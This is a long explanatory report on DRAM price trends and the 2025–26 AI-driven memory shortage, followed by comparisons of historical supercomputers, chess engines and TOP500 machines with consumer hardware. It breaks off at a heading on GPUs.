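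AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* adjusted McCallum's prices for inflation and fitted exponential curves to them. From 1957 to 2018 the price fell by about 36 percent a year, or tenfold every 5.1 years. From 2010 it fell by only 15 percent a year, a rate at which a tenfold drop would take 14 years. A second dataset, from the market research firm Objective Analysis, shows similar declines of 33 percent a year from 1991 to 2019 and 12 percent a year from 2010. The second dataset may not be independent confirmation, since AI Impacts could not rule out that one dataset draws on the other or that both share sources.

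The choice of years also affects the later rate. The McCallum fit starts in 2010, when a shortage had raised prices, which makes the decline look faster. It ends in 2018, near the top of another boom, which makes the decline look slower. But the Objective Analysis data continue into the 2019 slump and still give a low rate, so the slowdown is probably real. Someone who extended the 36 percent annual decline from 2010 would have expected memory to be 87 times cheaper by 2020, whereas a decline of 15 percent a year makes it five times cheaper.

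### What the price series measures

McCallum's figures are the lowest advertised prices, not adjusted for inflation. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which continues the series, warns that they are not average or contract prices, and that nobody has confirmed a sale at each price. The series uses McCallum's figures up to mid-2024 and then the price of the cheapest new consumer module on Amazon each month, so the method changed shortly before the shortage. The entries before 1970 are for earlier technologies, such as magnetic cores, so the 61-year trend covers more than DRAM.

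Large buyers often paid much less than the advertised price. In Linux-Magazin's *How much money for memory?*, a former Bell Laboratories engineer recalls that around 1980 the computer maker Digital charged about $10,000 per megabyte of memory for its VAX machines. Two rival suppliers first offered half that price, and one dropped to $1,000 after a bidding war. The engineer also remembers that the boards used 256-kilobit chips, which makers did not sell until a few years later, so the $1,000 offer may date from nearer the middle of the decade. Even so, the tenfold price difference between suppliers of the same part is as large as the fall in price over five years of the long-run trend.

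Some published versions of the series don't show price increases. HolonIQ's *Computing efficiency has halved every 1.5 years over the last 60 years* (2023) gives, for each year, the lowest price recorded up to that year, so its line never rises and a shortage would appear only as a flat stretch.

### Why the decline slowed

Capacitors are much harder to shrink than transistors. A smaller transistor still works as a switch, but a smaller capacitor holds less charge and gives the sense amplifier a weaker signal. In the example above, halving the cell's capacitance reduces the change on the bitline from 0.11 volts to 0.06. Noise and small differences between cells do not shrink to match, so the amplifier misreads more bits.

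A capacitor's capacitance depends on the area of its plates and on the thickness and material of the insulator between them. Designers therefore had to build upwards to keep the plate area nearly constant as the cell's footprint halved with each generation. Patel and colleagues report that today's capacitors are cylinders approaching 100 times as tall as they are wide, and that each holds only tens of thousands of electrons. Making the cylinders even taller requires etching deeper holes of the same width without letting them bend or merge, and a thinner insulator lets more charge leak through. Patel and colleagues add that the bitlines and sense amplifiers, once a minor concern, have become the main limit.

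As a result, DRAM density has only doubled in the past ten years, by their estimate. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, measured the capacity of a single chip instead. It used to quadruple every three to six years, but the quadrupling that began with the 8-gigabit (1-gigabyte) chip of 2014 will take more than ten. The two figures differ partly because a maker can also raise a chip's capacity by making it larger, which does little to lower the cost per bit.

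If density doubles in ten years and the cost of a wafer stays the same, the cost per bit falls by 7 percent a year. Prices after 2010 fell faster than that, partly because density was still growing more quickly at the start of the period. Manufacturing is still improving, and Samsung's newest process yields about 70 percent more bits per wafer than the one two generations earlier, or about 30 percent more per generation. But because technology now lowers costs so slowly, supply and demand have more influence on the price in any given year than they used to.

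### Booms and busts

McCallum's series shows several long interruptions in the decline of memory prices. In 1988 the price more than doubled, after Japanese makers had cut output during a slump and a trade agreement between Japan and the United States had set minimum prices. The price took about two years to return to its 1987 level. From 1992 to 1995 it stayed close to $30 per megabyte, although the long-run trend would have cut it by almost three quarters over that period. It then fell by more than 80 percent in 1996.

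Patel and colleagues trace the shortage of the 1990s to Microsoft Windows. Its graphical interface raised the memory in a typical PC from 1 or 2 megabytes to between 4 and 8, while PC sales were growing by at least 10 percent a year. Memory makers had built few factories during the previous downturn, and they could not meet demand in 1993 and 1994 even with most factories running at full capacity. The leading makers' gross margins (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose well above 50 percent. Makers announced about 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996, and the resulting glut drove many companies out of the business.

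The same sequence has followed most booms since. A new factory costs around $20 billion and takes years to build and bring to full output, so high prices cannot increase supply much at first. The new factories then usually open at about the same time. Because the money to build them is already spent, makers lose less by running them than by closing them, and they keep producing as prices fall, as long as each chip sells for more than the cost of materials and power. They also keep moving to finer processes, which adds more bits to the supply. Earlier booms mostly turned into slumps within one or two years.

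Smartphones and the first large cloud data centres drove a short boom that began in 2009. The contract price of a memory module, almost certainly 2 gigabytes, peaked at about $46.50 in the first half of 2010 and fell to $25 by November. Large data centres also drove the boom of 2017 and 2018, when DRAM prices rose by about 90 percent, according to *Memory's $200B Inflection* (Bajarin, 2026). During the pandemic, customers who feared running out placed the same order with several suppliers, so makers could not tell how much memory customers needed. A glut followed, and by 2023 the memory industry's revenue had fallen to between $85 billion and $90 billion.

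Each slump removed some of the weaker makers, and the number of major ones fell from about 20 in the mid-1990s to three or four today. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States now earn almost 90% of DRAM revenue. After the losses of 2018 and 2019, they also became slower to build factories. During the pandemic boom they mostly improved existing factories instead of adding new ones, which left less spare capacity for the next surge in demand.

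### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

In *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, Hutcheson (2025) described the shortage as in some ways a classic reversal of the 2023 glut. The new element was the size of demand from companies building AI data centres. They needed memory for AI chips and the servers around them, and could pay far more for it than makers of phones and laptops. The research firm Counterpoint forecast that servers would account for 56 percent of memory revenue in 2026, up from 37 percent in 2025 (The Korea Times, 2026).

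AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for the same wafers. Micron has estimated that HBM takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits, because its chips are larger and more of them fail. At that ratio, if a maker moves 10 percent of its wafers from DDR5 to HBM, its output of ordinary memory falls by 10 percent and its total output of bits by almost 7 percent.

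AI also raised demand for ordinary DRAM. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by using other software, do much of their work on a server's general-purpose processors, which use DDR5 and similar types of DRAM. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) describes a shift from one such processor for every four GPUs towards one for every GPU. Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) reports that each of these processors in Nvidia's latest server racks has up to 1.5 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, almost three times as much as in the previous generation.

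A moderate shortage can raise prices several-fold if buyers are reluctant to buy less. Suppose buyers purchase only about 2 percent less when the price rises by 10 percent, and at the old price they want 30 percent more memory than makers can produce. The price then has to rise 3.7-fold before demand falls to match supply. These figures are hypothetical, but data-centre builders may be even less sensitive to price than this example assumes, since an expensive AI chip is useless without memory.

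Memory makers have committed much of their future output to contracts. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) found in the companies' earnings reports that these contracts last three to five years. Samsung plans to allocate 60 to 70 percent of its capacity to them. Micron had 16, covering 20 percent of its DRAM supply, and expected such contracts to eventually bring in at least half of its revenue.

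Burke and colleagues argue that the contracts will keep prices high for consumers by preventing the slump that used to follow a boom. Contracts make a shortage worse for buyers without them. If 65 percent of output is promised and total output falls 10 percent short of plan, those buyers get 29 percent less than planned. But contracts also give makers the confidence to build factories, and they can hold prices down. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that price ceilings in such agreements now apply to nearly half of the volume that customers buy. TrendForce says price increases are slowing because of these ceilings and because phone and PC makers can hardly absorb more.

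### Prices in 2026

Prices from different parts of the market are easier to compare per gigabyte.

| Date | What the buyer gets | Price | Per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 64-gigabyte DDR5 kit, retail | $240 | $3.75 |
| October 2025 | 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, contract | $8.70 | $4.35 |
| March 2026 | 64-gigabyte DDR5 kit, retail | $950 | $14.84 |
| July 2026 | Cheapest DDR5, retail | | $11.41 |
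| September 2026 | 64-gigabyte DDR5 kit, retail | $1,300–1,400 | $20–22 |
| September 2026 | 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, contract | $48 | $24 |
| October 2026 | 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, for PCs | $27.50 | $27.50 |
| November 2026 | 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit, retail average | $675 | $21 |

The retail prices for September of both years come from Burke and colleagues, and the chip prices come from TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. A single buyer noted the March figure in Battlepenguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026). *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) gives the latest figure, an American average that was still rising at the end of November. This average agrees with the September prices for larger kits.

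The July figure is lower than those around it mainly because it is the cheapest offer on the market, as in McCallum's series, while the others are typical prices. It is therefore the one to compare with the historical record. Memory first fell to that price, in nominal terms, around 2008, and was at about the same price at the end of 2010, as that year's boom faded. TechSpot (2026) reported a similar comparison by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who put August prices back at their 2007 level and called the surge a "historical anomaly".

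Consumer prices have risen by about half since 2008, so $11.41 in 2026 is worth about $7.50 in 2008 money. The shortage therefore set real prices back by fewer years than it did nominal prices. It also hasn't undone the technical progress of those years. TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) reports that makers' costs per bit have kept falling while selling prices have risen, and forecasts that the industry will earn $1.6 trillion in operating profit on $2 trillion of revenue from 2026 to 2028. At that margin, makers could cut prices a long way and still cover their costs.

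Old memory has become scarce too. DDR4, which most PCs used until a few years ago, cost more per gigabyte in October 2026 than the newer DDR5 had cost in September. Households can no longer save money by buying the previous generation. According to Counterpoint Research (2026), makers are closing down production of older types to make more server memory.

### Revenue is not price

Counterpoint estimates that global DRAM revenue was almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369 percent more than a year earlier. TrendForce's figures show nearly the same growth, from $41.4 billion to $192.6 billion. The 2025 figure appears in TelecomLead's *Global DRAM Market Poised for Strong Price Surge in Late 2025* (2025).

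News reports often set the 369 percent rise in revenue beside a rise of about 4 percent in shipments, measured in bits, but the two figures cover different periods. The 369 percent is growth over a year, while the 4 percent is growth since the previous quarter, as 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) makes clear. They therefore can't be combined to show that the average price rose 4.5-fold in a year (4.69 divided by 1.04). In January, Counterpoint expected DRAM production to grow by 24 percent over 2026. If shipments in the third quarter were 24 percent higher than a year earlier, the average price rose about 3.8-fold. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by 24.5 percent by TrendForce's count and shipments by about 4 percent, so the average price rose by about 20 percent.

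The average price across all types of DRAM was $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter, or about $15 per gigabyte. This average also changes when customers buy a different mix, such as more server modules and fewer phone chips, so it does not track the price of any one product. The contract price of the 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose 5.5-fold between October 2025 and September 2026, much more than the average. Revenue from all DDR types combined rose sixfold in a year, while revenue from HBM almost doubled.

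### The price of high-bandwidth memory

Even before the shortage, HBM was getting more expensive while ordinary DRAM was getting cheaper. Ma and Patterson found that HBM's price per gigabyte and its price per unit of bandwidth both rose 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, or 16 percent a year. The price per gigabyte of DDR4 fell 46 percent between 2022 and 2025, or 19 percent a year.

Ma and Patterson attribute the rise to HBM becoming harder to manufacture. The first HBM stacks, in 2013, had up to four DRAM chips, while stacks in 2026 can have 16. The manufacturer has to thin each chip, cut thousands of vertical connections through it and bond it to its neighbours, and one failure can ruin the whole stack. If each layer succeeds 99 percent of the time, 96 percent of four-layer stacks will work, but only 85 percent of 16-layer stacks will. Ordinary DRAM doesn't have this problem, because a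 manufacturer can discard a bad chip without losing any others.

Part of the gap between the two trends may be temporary. The DDR4 figures start near the end of the pandemic boom and run through the 2023 glut, which would have lowered prices even without technical progress. Evidence on HBM prices is also limited, because makers sell the memory to a few AI chip companies under confidential contracts. Stanford describes the available prices as sparse estimates by analysts.

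HBM prices did not follow the 2026 surge in ordinary memory prices, because customers had fixed many of them in advance. In the second quarter the average HBM price was lower than a year earlier, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026), because the existing generation had become cheaper and the next one, HBM4, was late. Bloomingbit (2026) reported that by June ordinary DRAM had come to cost more per gigabit than HBM, which is harder to make. That gave makers a reason to demand more for HBM or to return wafers to ordinary memory. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte.

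Ma and Patterson expect that in the long run HBM will again become more expensive and ordinary DRAM cheaper. If they are right, PC memory prices are a poor guide to the cost of memory in AI data centres.

Expensive memory also reduces how much other equipment an AI company can buy. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast that DRAM and flash, which is used for permanent storage, would together make up 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. It also forecast that their total capital spending would grow by 50 percent in 2027. If both forecasts are right, spending on memory will more than double, while spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, will fall by 9 percent. TrendForce has since lowered its forecasts of memory revenue in 2027, so other spending may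 fall by less.

### How long the shortage may last

Memory makers expect a long shortage. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year the industry had ever seen and that demand would exceed supply even beyond 2030. Counterpoint expects supply to stay tight because most of the large new factories will not start production until 2028. In October, industry sources told Han that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters (*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, 2026). TrendForce, by contrast, expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter.

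TrendForce is also more optimistic about prices, which it expects to stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) compares this forecast with the makers' own. TrendForce forecasts the following quarterly price increases for ordinary DRAM.

| Quarter | Forecast increase |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% |
| First quarter of 2027 | 5–10% |
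| Second quarter of 2027 | 3–8% |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 0–5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 0–5% |

Together, the increases for 2027 would raise prices by 8 to 31 percent over the year. "Stable" here means that prices stay near their peak. The two views of 2027 are closer than the headlines suggest, since prices can level off while memory remains scarce. They differ on 2028, when the outcome depends on whether demand from AI companies grows as fast as the output of the new factories.

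The makers know their own building plans best, but they also benefit when customers believe in a long shortage and sign long contracts. TrendForce has no factories, so it lacks that incentive, but its forecasts change quickly. On 6 November it expected price increases to accelerate in the first quarter of 2027, and twelve days later it expected them to slow. Past booms support TrendForce's forecast, because none lasted as long as the makers now predict. The market for flash memory, which the same Korean companies supply to the same data centres, also supports it. TrendForce expects flash prices to be flat or slightly down in the first quarter of 2027 and to fall from the second, because makers are producing too much, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). The makers' forecast has some support too, because DRAM density now grows so slowly that they depend more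 on new buildings for extra output than they did in the 1990s.

Even a slump might not bring memory back to its 2025 prices at once. The 16-gigabit DDR5 chip would have to fall from $48 to $8.70, its price in October 2025. This would take more than ten years if prices fell 15 percent a year, the rate AI Impacts found for the period after 2010, and almost four at the older rate of 36 percent. Prices fall faster in a glut, but a drop of 60 percent, like the one Patel and colleagues describe for the mid-1990s, would still leave the chip at about $19, more than twice its October 2025 price. To forecast the price of memory in 2030, one therefore has to guess where in the cycle that year will fall, which the long-run trend does little to show.

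### Phones and personal computers

Makers of phones and PCs now compete with data centres for memory from the same factories. Memory made up more than 10 percent of the cost of parts in an iPhone 17 Pro Max in 2025, according to Counterpoint, and can make up 20 percent or more in top phones with the most memory. Cheap phones have little profit margin to absorb higher memory costs. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20 percent, TechRadar reported in November. Samsung earned a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter, mostly from memory, while its division for phones and network equipment made a loss.

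In September the research firm IDC expected the average price of a smartphone to rise by 27.6 percent in 2026, to $581, and shipments to fall by 16.7 percent. By early December it expected the price to rise by about 29 percent and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent. Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox consoles by $100 to $150 in August, and said it expected the cost of their memory and storage to double again by the autumn of 2027.

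Buyers who need a lot of memory have lost the most. Burke and colleagues paid $1,060 in 2024 for 128 gigabytes of DDR5 for a video-editing machine. In September 2026 that product was no longer on sale, and a third-party seller was asking $6,800 for a similar one. Small companies that used to buy their own servers face the same increase, which orders from cloud companies helped cause. Many now rent computing from those cloud companies instead.

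## Supercomputers that consumer machines later matched

Supercomputers are among the fastest machines of their day, and government laboratories or large companies usually buy them. The time consumer machines take to match one differs for speed and memory. Home computers matched the peak speed of the Cray-2, the fastest machine of 1985, after about 15 years, but a typical new PC did not have as much memory until about 2008.

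### The Cray-2

Datapro Research's *Cray Research Supercomputers* (1986) lists the Cray-2 at $17.6 million, including four processors, 2 gigabytes of memory, an operating system and compilers. Each processor could complete two 64-bit operations in a cycle of 4.1 nanoseconds, for a combined peak of about 1.9 billion FLOP/s. According to Cray Research, the memory took up nearly 75,000 of the machine's 240,000 chips. The company charged $1 million to increase memory from 32 to 64 megabytes on its older X-MP machines, or about $31,000 per megabyte, when PC memory cost a few hundred dollars per megabyte.

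| Property of the Cray-2 | Value | When home computers matched it | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 244 MHz | 1997 (Pentium II) | 12 |
| Peak speed, 64-bit | 1.9 billion FLOP/s | March 2000 (1 GHz Athlon) | 15 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 gigabytes per second | 2004, common from 2006 | 19–21 |
| Memory capacity | 2 gigabytes | about 2008 (typical new PC) | 23 |

AMD's 1 GHz Athlon cost $1,299 at launch and could do two 64-bit operations per cycle, so its peak was 2 billion FLOP/s. A few desktop machines of the time could hold 2 gigabytes of memory, but that much would have cost about $2,250, and a typical new PC had only 128 megabytes. By 2005, the price of 2 gigabytes had fallen to about $390. The later date in the table is therefore when 2 gigabytes became normal, though a buyer willing to pay more could have had it several years earlier. Cray also sold larger versions of the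 machine, and the *Cray-2 Range page* describes one with 512 million 64-bit words, or 4 gigabytes, which a typical PC reached in about 2010.

The Athlon's peak speed was also harder to reach on large problems. The Cray-2's memory could deliver a billion 64-bit numbers per second, about one for every two operations at peak. The Athlon's memory could deliver only about one for every 15, so a program that processed a lot of data would have left most of the chip's arithmetic units idle. Hackaday's *NASA Shows Off Its Big Computer In 1986* (2018) notes that the Cray-2 had trouble reaching its peak too.

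A fairer comparison uses a program that both machines have run, usually LINPACK, which measures how fast a computer solves a large set of linear equations. In 2012 the computer scientist Piotr Luszczek presented results in which Apple's iPad 2, a $499 tablet from 2011, matched the Cray-2's LINPACK speed. The tablet had a quarter of the Cray's memory.

### ASCI Red

ASCI Red was the first computer to exceed a trillion FLOP/s on LINPACK. The US Department of Energy wanted it to simulate nuclear weapons, which the country had stopped testing. Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995) reported a $46 million agreement between Intel and Sandia National Laboratories for a machine with more than 9,000 processors. These were Pentium Pros, which Intel also sold for PCs.

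*An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* (Mattson and Henry, 1998) reports that the unfinished machine ran LINPACK at 1.06 trillion FLOP/s on 7,264 processors in December 1996. The full machine reached 1.34 trillion in June 1997, against a theoretical peak of 1.8 trillion.

Eleven years later, AMD (2008) announced the Radeon HD 4850 as "the first teraFLOPS graphics card". It cost $199 (Shimpi and Wilson, *The Radeon HD 4850 & 4870*, 2008). Its peak of a trillion FLOP/s was for 32-bit arithmetic, whereas ASCI Red had set its record in 64-bit arithmetic. Each of the card's 800 arithmetic units could do a 32-bit multiplication and an addition in every cycle at 625 MHz, and 800 × 2 × 625 million is a trillion. For 64-bit numbers, the units had to work in groups of five, which cut the peak to 200 billion FLOP/s.

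The first consumer card to pass a trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits, the two-chip AMD Radeon HD 6990, came almost three years later. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Radeon HD 6990 4 GB Review* gives its 64-bit peak as 1.27 trillion FLOP/s, and AnandTech's *AMD's Radeon HD 6990* (2011) lists it at $700 in March 2011. Smith (2012), in *AMD Radeon HD 7970 GHz Edition Review*, says AMD was the first GPU maker to pass a trillion at 64 bits, with a $499 card from June 2012, but this is true only of single-chip cards.

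| | ASCI Red (1997) | Radeon HD 4850 (2008) | Radeon HD 6990 (2011) | GeForce RTX 5090 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $46 million | $199 | $700 | $1,999 |
| 32-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 105 |
| 64-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.27 | 1.6 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 594 | 0.5 | 4 | 32 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 2,400 | 64 | 320 | 1,792 |

The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top consumer card of 2025, has about 58 times the 32-bit peak of ASCI Red but is below it in every other row. Games hardly use 64-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia gives its consumer cards few units for it and sells fast 64-bit chips to laboratories and data centres. A few earlier consumer cards were faster at 64-bit arithmetic. AMD's two-chip Radeon HD 7990 of 2013, at $999, reached about 2 trillion 64-bit operations per second.

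ASCI Red's memory would still be expensive to match. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* gives it 1,212 gigabytes, twice Mattson and Henry's figure. The larger number probably dates from 1999, when Sandia upgraded the processors and memory. That much DDR5 would cost around $25,500 at the average retail price of November 2026, about $21 per gigabyte, compared with about $4,500 in September 2025. A household would also need a workstation or server to hold it, because ordinary desktop machines take at most about 256 gigabytes.

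Organisations got cheap computing at this scale much sooner than individuals did, by connecting many consumer machines. In 2003 Virginia Tech joined 1,100 Power Mac G5 desktop computers into a cluster for $5.2 million. The cluster ran LINPACK at more than 10 trillion FLOP/s and provided roughly 70 times as much speed per dollar as ASCI Red.

### Why peak speed flatters the newcomer

The Radeon HD 4850 reaches its peak of a trillion FLOP/s only when a program gives every arithmetic unit both a multiplication and an addition in each cycle. In a calculation made only of additions that each need the previous result, only one unit in each group of five works, at half its capacity, so the card runs at 10 percent of its peak. Shimpi and Wilson observed that the faster HD 4870, which uses the same chip, fell further short of its theoretical performance than Nvidia's rival cards, and they preferred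 to test the cards with games.

Supercomputers fall short of their peaks too. ASCI Red reached about 74 percent of its peak on LINPACK, but few programs use a computer as efficiently as LINPACK does. In 1997 a team simulated the motion of bodies under gravity on it at 430 billion FLOP/s, less than a quarter of the peak. Before Intel built ASCI Red, Route Fifty had warned that only a few applications might ever reach a trillion FLOP/s. Most comparisons of new cards with old supercomputers use the card's peak but the supercomputer's LINPACK result, which makes the card look better than it is.

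Memory bandwidth widens the gap. To run at peak speed, ASCI Red had to do about six operations on each 64-bit number it fetched from memory, while the HD 4850 had to do about 63 on each 32-bit number. Some calculations, such as multiplying large matrices, reuse each number that often, but many physical simulations do not.

The HD 4850 is slower still on a problem that doesn't fit in its memory. ASCI Red could read its whole 594 gigabytes in a quarter of a second, because each of its 4,536 compute nodes had its own memory and all of them could read at once. The HD 4850 would have had to fetch the same data in pieces from the rest of the PC at no more than 8 gigabytes per second, so a single pass would have taken at least 74 seconds, or well over an hour from a hard disk of the time. The buyer could instead have spread the problem over 1,188 cards for $236,000, plus the price of the PCs and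 network to run them.

The single card has an advantage because it doesn't depend on a network. Only about 52 gigabytes per second could pass between the two halves of ASCI Red, a small fraction of the rate at which the nodes could read their own memories, so programmers had to keep most data close to the processor that used it. A problem that fits in half a gigabyte and needs only 32-bit precision avoids this limit on a single card, and may well run faster there than it did on ASCI Red.

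These differences can distort a forecast. If one compares ASCI Red's price per unit of peak speed with the HD 4850's, performance per dollar appears to have almost tripled every year from 1997 to 2008. Using the HD 6990's 64-bit peak instead lowers the apparent rate to slightly more than a doubling each year. Even that rate is too high, because ASCI Red's $46 million price also covered memory, disks, cabinets and a network.

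Cheap peak speed has affected AI forecasts before. Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, a 2009 essay, describes a prediction from two years earlier that $1,000 would buy enough computing for AI by around 2020. Graphics cards had since begun to offer a couple of trillion FLOP/s for about $500, so its author concluded that a hobbyist could already afford a machine with enough computing for AI, at least in raw speed.

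### Deep Blue and the programs that needed less

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The machine had 30 general-purpose processors with a gigabyte of memory each, and 480 chips that IBM designed only for chess. It could search about 200 million positions per second, although its designers later put the average during the match at 126 million. IBM never sold Deep Blue, so it has no list price.

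The Foresight Institute rates Deep Blue at 10^12.5 (about 3 trillion) operations per second for chess only, a figure that Hans Moravec also used in forecasts of brain-scale hardware. This equals roughly 16,000 ordinary operations per chess position. On the LINPACK benchmark, which could not use the chess chips, Deep Blue ran at 11 billion FLOP/s and ranked 259th in the world.

PCs beat a world chess champion long before they could search as many positions per second as Deep Blue. In late 2006 the commercial program Deep Fritz defeated the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 points to 2. It ran on a PC with two Intel processors that cost about $850 each, and searched around 8 million positions per second, 4 percent of Deep Blue's 200 million. Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move in the second game, but Deep Fritz would still have won the match if that game had been a draw. In 2009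 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won nine games and drew one at a tournament in Buenos Aires. Its opponents were weaker than Kramnik, but it searched fewer than 20,000 positions per second.

Later programs needed to search fewer positions because they wasted less work on bad moves. If a program considers *b* moves at each turn, looking *d* turns ahead takes about *b*^*d* positions. A typical position has about 35 legal moves. Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot change the result, and at best reduces *b* to the square root of 35, or about 6. In three minutes at full speed, Deep Blue could search 36 billion positions, enough for 13 or 14 turns at *b* = 6. Programmers then found ways to drop moves that looked unpromising, at some risk of missing a good one. If this lowers *b* to 3, a PC searching 8 million positions per second looks 19 turns ahead in the same time.

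### Modern chess programs on old hardware

Running a new chess program at an old computer's speed separates the contribution of software from that of hardware. In 2020 Michael Hippke tested Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, this way by limiting the computing it could use. On a modern PC it played at about 3,400 on the Elo scale used in competitive chess. With the computing of a 300 MHz Pentium II from 1997, it still reached about 3,000. That is about 150 points above Kasparov's peak rating of 2,851, a lead that corresponds to an expected score of 70 percent. Hippke estimated that Stockfish could have matched Kasparov on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a home computer from 1994.

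Real PC programs reached that level about ten years after 1994, so better software gave roughly the same gain as a decade of hardware progress. Hippke also described the gain as equivalent to about a hundred times more computing. The estimate is rough because ratings from games between programs do not correspond exactly to human ratings, and because Hippke simulated the old machines' speed instead of using the machines. Katja Grace similarly concluded in a 2013 review that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that hardware might account for about half of this, although the estimates varied widely.

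Even if a 1994 PC was fast enough to run a program like Stockfish, developing the program depended on later hardware. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change in thousands of games on volunteers' computers, which they could not have done with the hardware of 1994. Newer methods may also depend more on fast machines. Hippke found that chess programs based on neural networks lost more strength than Stockfish when their computing was cut. Still, the chess record shows that the hardware of the first machine to do a task can be a poor guide to when an affordable machine will do it. A forecast based on when a PC could search 200 million positions per second would have missed the 2006 match by many years, since Stockfish on a current desktop processor typically searches tens of millions.

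### How long a number-one machine stays ahead

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest computers by their LINPACK speed twice a year since June 1993. It shows how long the speed of a number-one machine remains high enough to make the list.

| Number-one machine | First list at the top | Speed (trillion FLOP/s) | First list that needed more for last place | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
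| CM-5 | June 1993 | 0.06 | June 2001 | 8 |
| ASCI Red | June 1997 | 1.07 | June 2005 | 8 |
| Earth Simulator | June 2002 | 35.9 | June 2011 | 9 |
| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1,026 | November 2019 | 11 |
| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | 2,566 | later than June 2025 | over 14 |

The table tracks the speed each machine had when it first took the top place, excluding later upgrades. Faster processors raised ASCI Red to 2.38 trillion FLOP/s in 1999 and kept it on the TOP500 list for longer. It still fell quickly, from 61st in June 2004 to 276th in November 2005, at an unchanged speed. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's ASCI Red, world's first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned* reports that it was still reliable and among the 500 fastest when the laboratory retired it in 2006. Sandia wanted to save the cost of space, power and cooling. ASCI Red used about 850 kilowatts, which at 10 cents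 per kilowatt-hour comes to about $750,000 a year.

The lag has lengthened. The speed needed for last place grew by 89 percent a year from 2001 to 2011, 50 percent a year from 2011 to 2019, and 16 percent a year from 2019 to 2025. In June 2025 the fastest machine on the list, El Capitan, was about 700 times as fast as the last. If the speed needed for last place kept growing by 16 percent a year, it would take 45 years to reach El Capitan's speed.

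Part of the reason is that the top machines gained speed from more processors as well as better ones. Hatfield (2019), in *Supercomputer trend data*, compared core counts in successive top machines. Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel of the 1990s had 140 cores, and China's Sunway TaihuLight of 2016 had 10.6 million. Total speed rose from 170 billion to 93,000 trillion FLOP/s, but speed per core rose only about sevenfold. A laboratory with a large enough budget can buy and power millions of cores, but a household can't.

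The TOP500 list probably exaggerates how much growth in overall computing power has slowed. Companies with large AI clusters mostly do not submit them, and Chinese centres have largely stopped entering new machines. Many AI buyers also care little about the 64-bit arithmetic that LINPACK measures.

Desktop machines take longer than the TOP500 list does to reach a former leader's speed, and their lag has grown too. In 64-bit arithmetic, a graphics card costing about $200 passed the CM-5 in 2007, after 14 years, and the HD 6990 passed ASCI Red's first TOP500 result, also after 14 years. The next leader, ASCI White, reached 4.9 trillion FLOP/s in 2000. Nvidia's Titan V exceeded that 17 years later, but it cost $2,999, more than most households would pay for a graphics card. No GeForce or Radeon card up to the RTX 5090 comes near the 64-bit speed of the 2002 leader, the Earth Simulator. Even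 in 32-bit arithmetic, consumer cards did not match it until 2022.

Advertised speeds can hide differences in numerical precision. In 2025 Nvidia began selling the DGX Spark, a $3,999 desktop computer, with a claimed speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second. That is about the speed that made the Roadrunner supercomputer famous in 2008, but the DGX Spark's figure is for operations on 4-bit numbers, while Roadrunner's was for 64-bit numbers.

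## Graphics processors and the price of arithmetic for AI

Arithmetic kept getting cheaper after clock rates stalled, mainly because of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that now train and run most AI models. Estimates of the time it takes for arithmetic per dollar to double range from 1.7 to about 3 years, depending on what the analyst counts. In 2026 the prices of existing GPUs rose steeply, so a dollar often bought less computing than it had a year earlier.

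### Thousands of simple units

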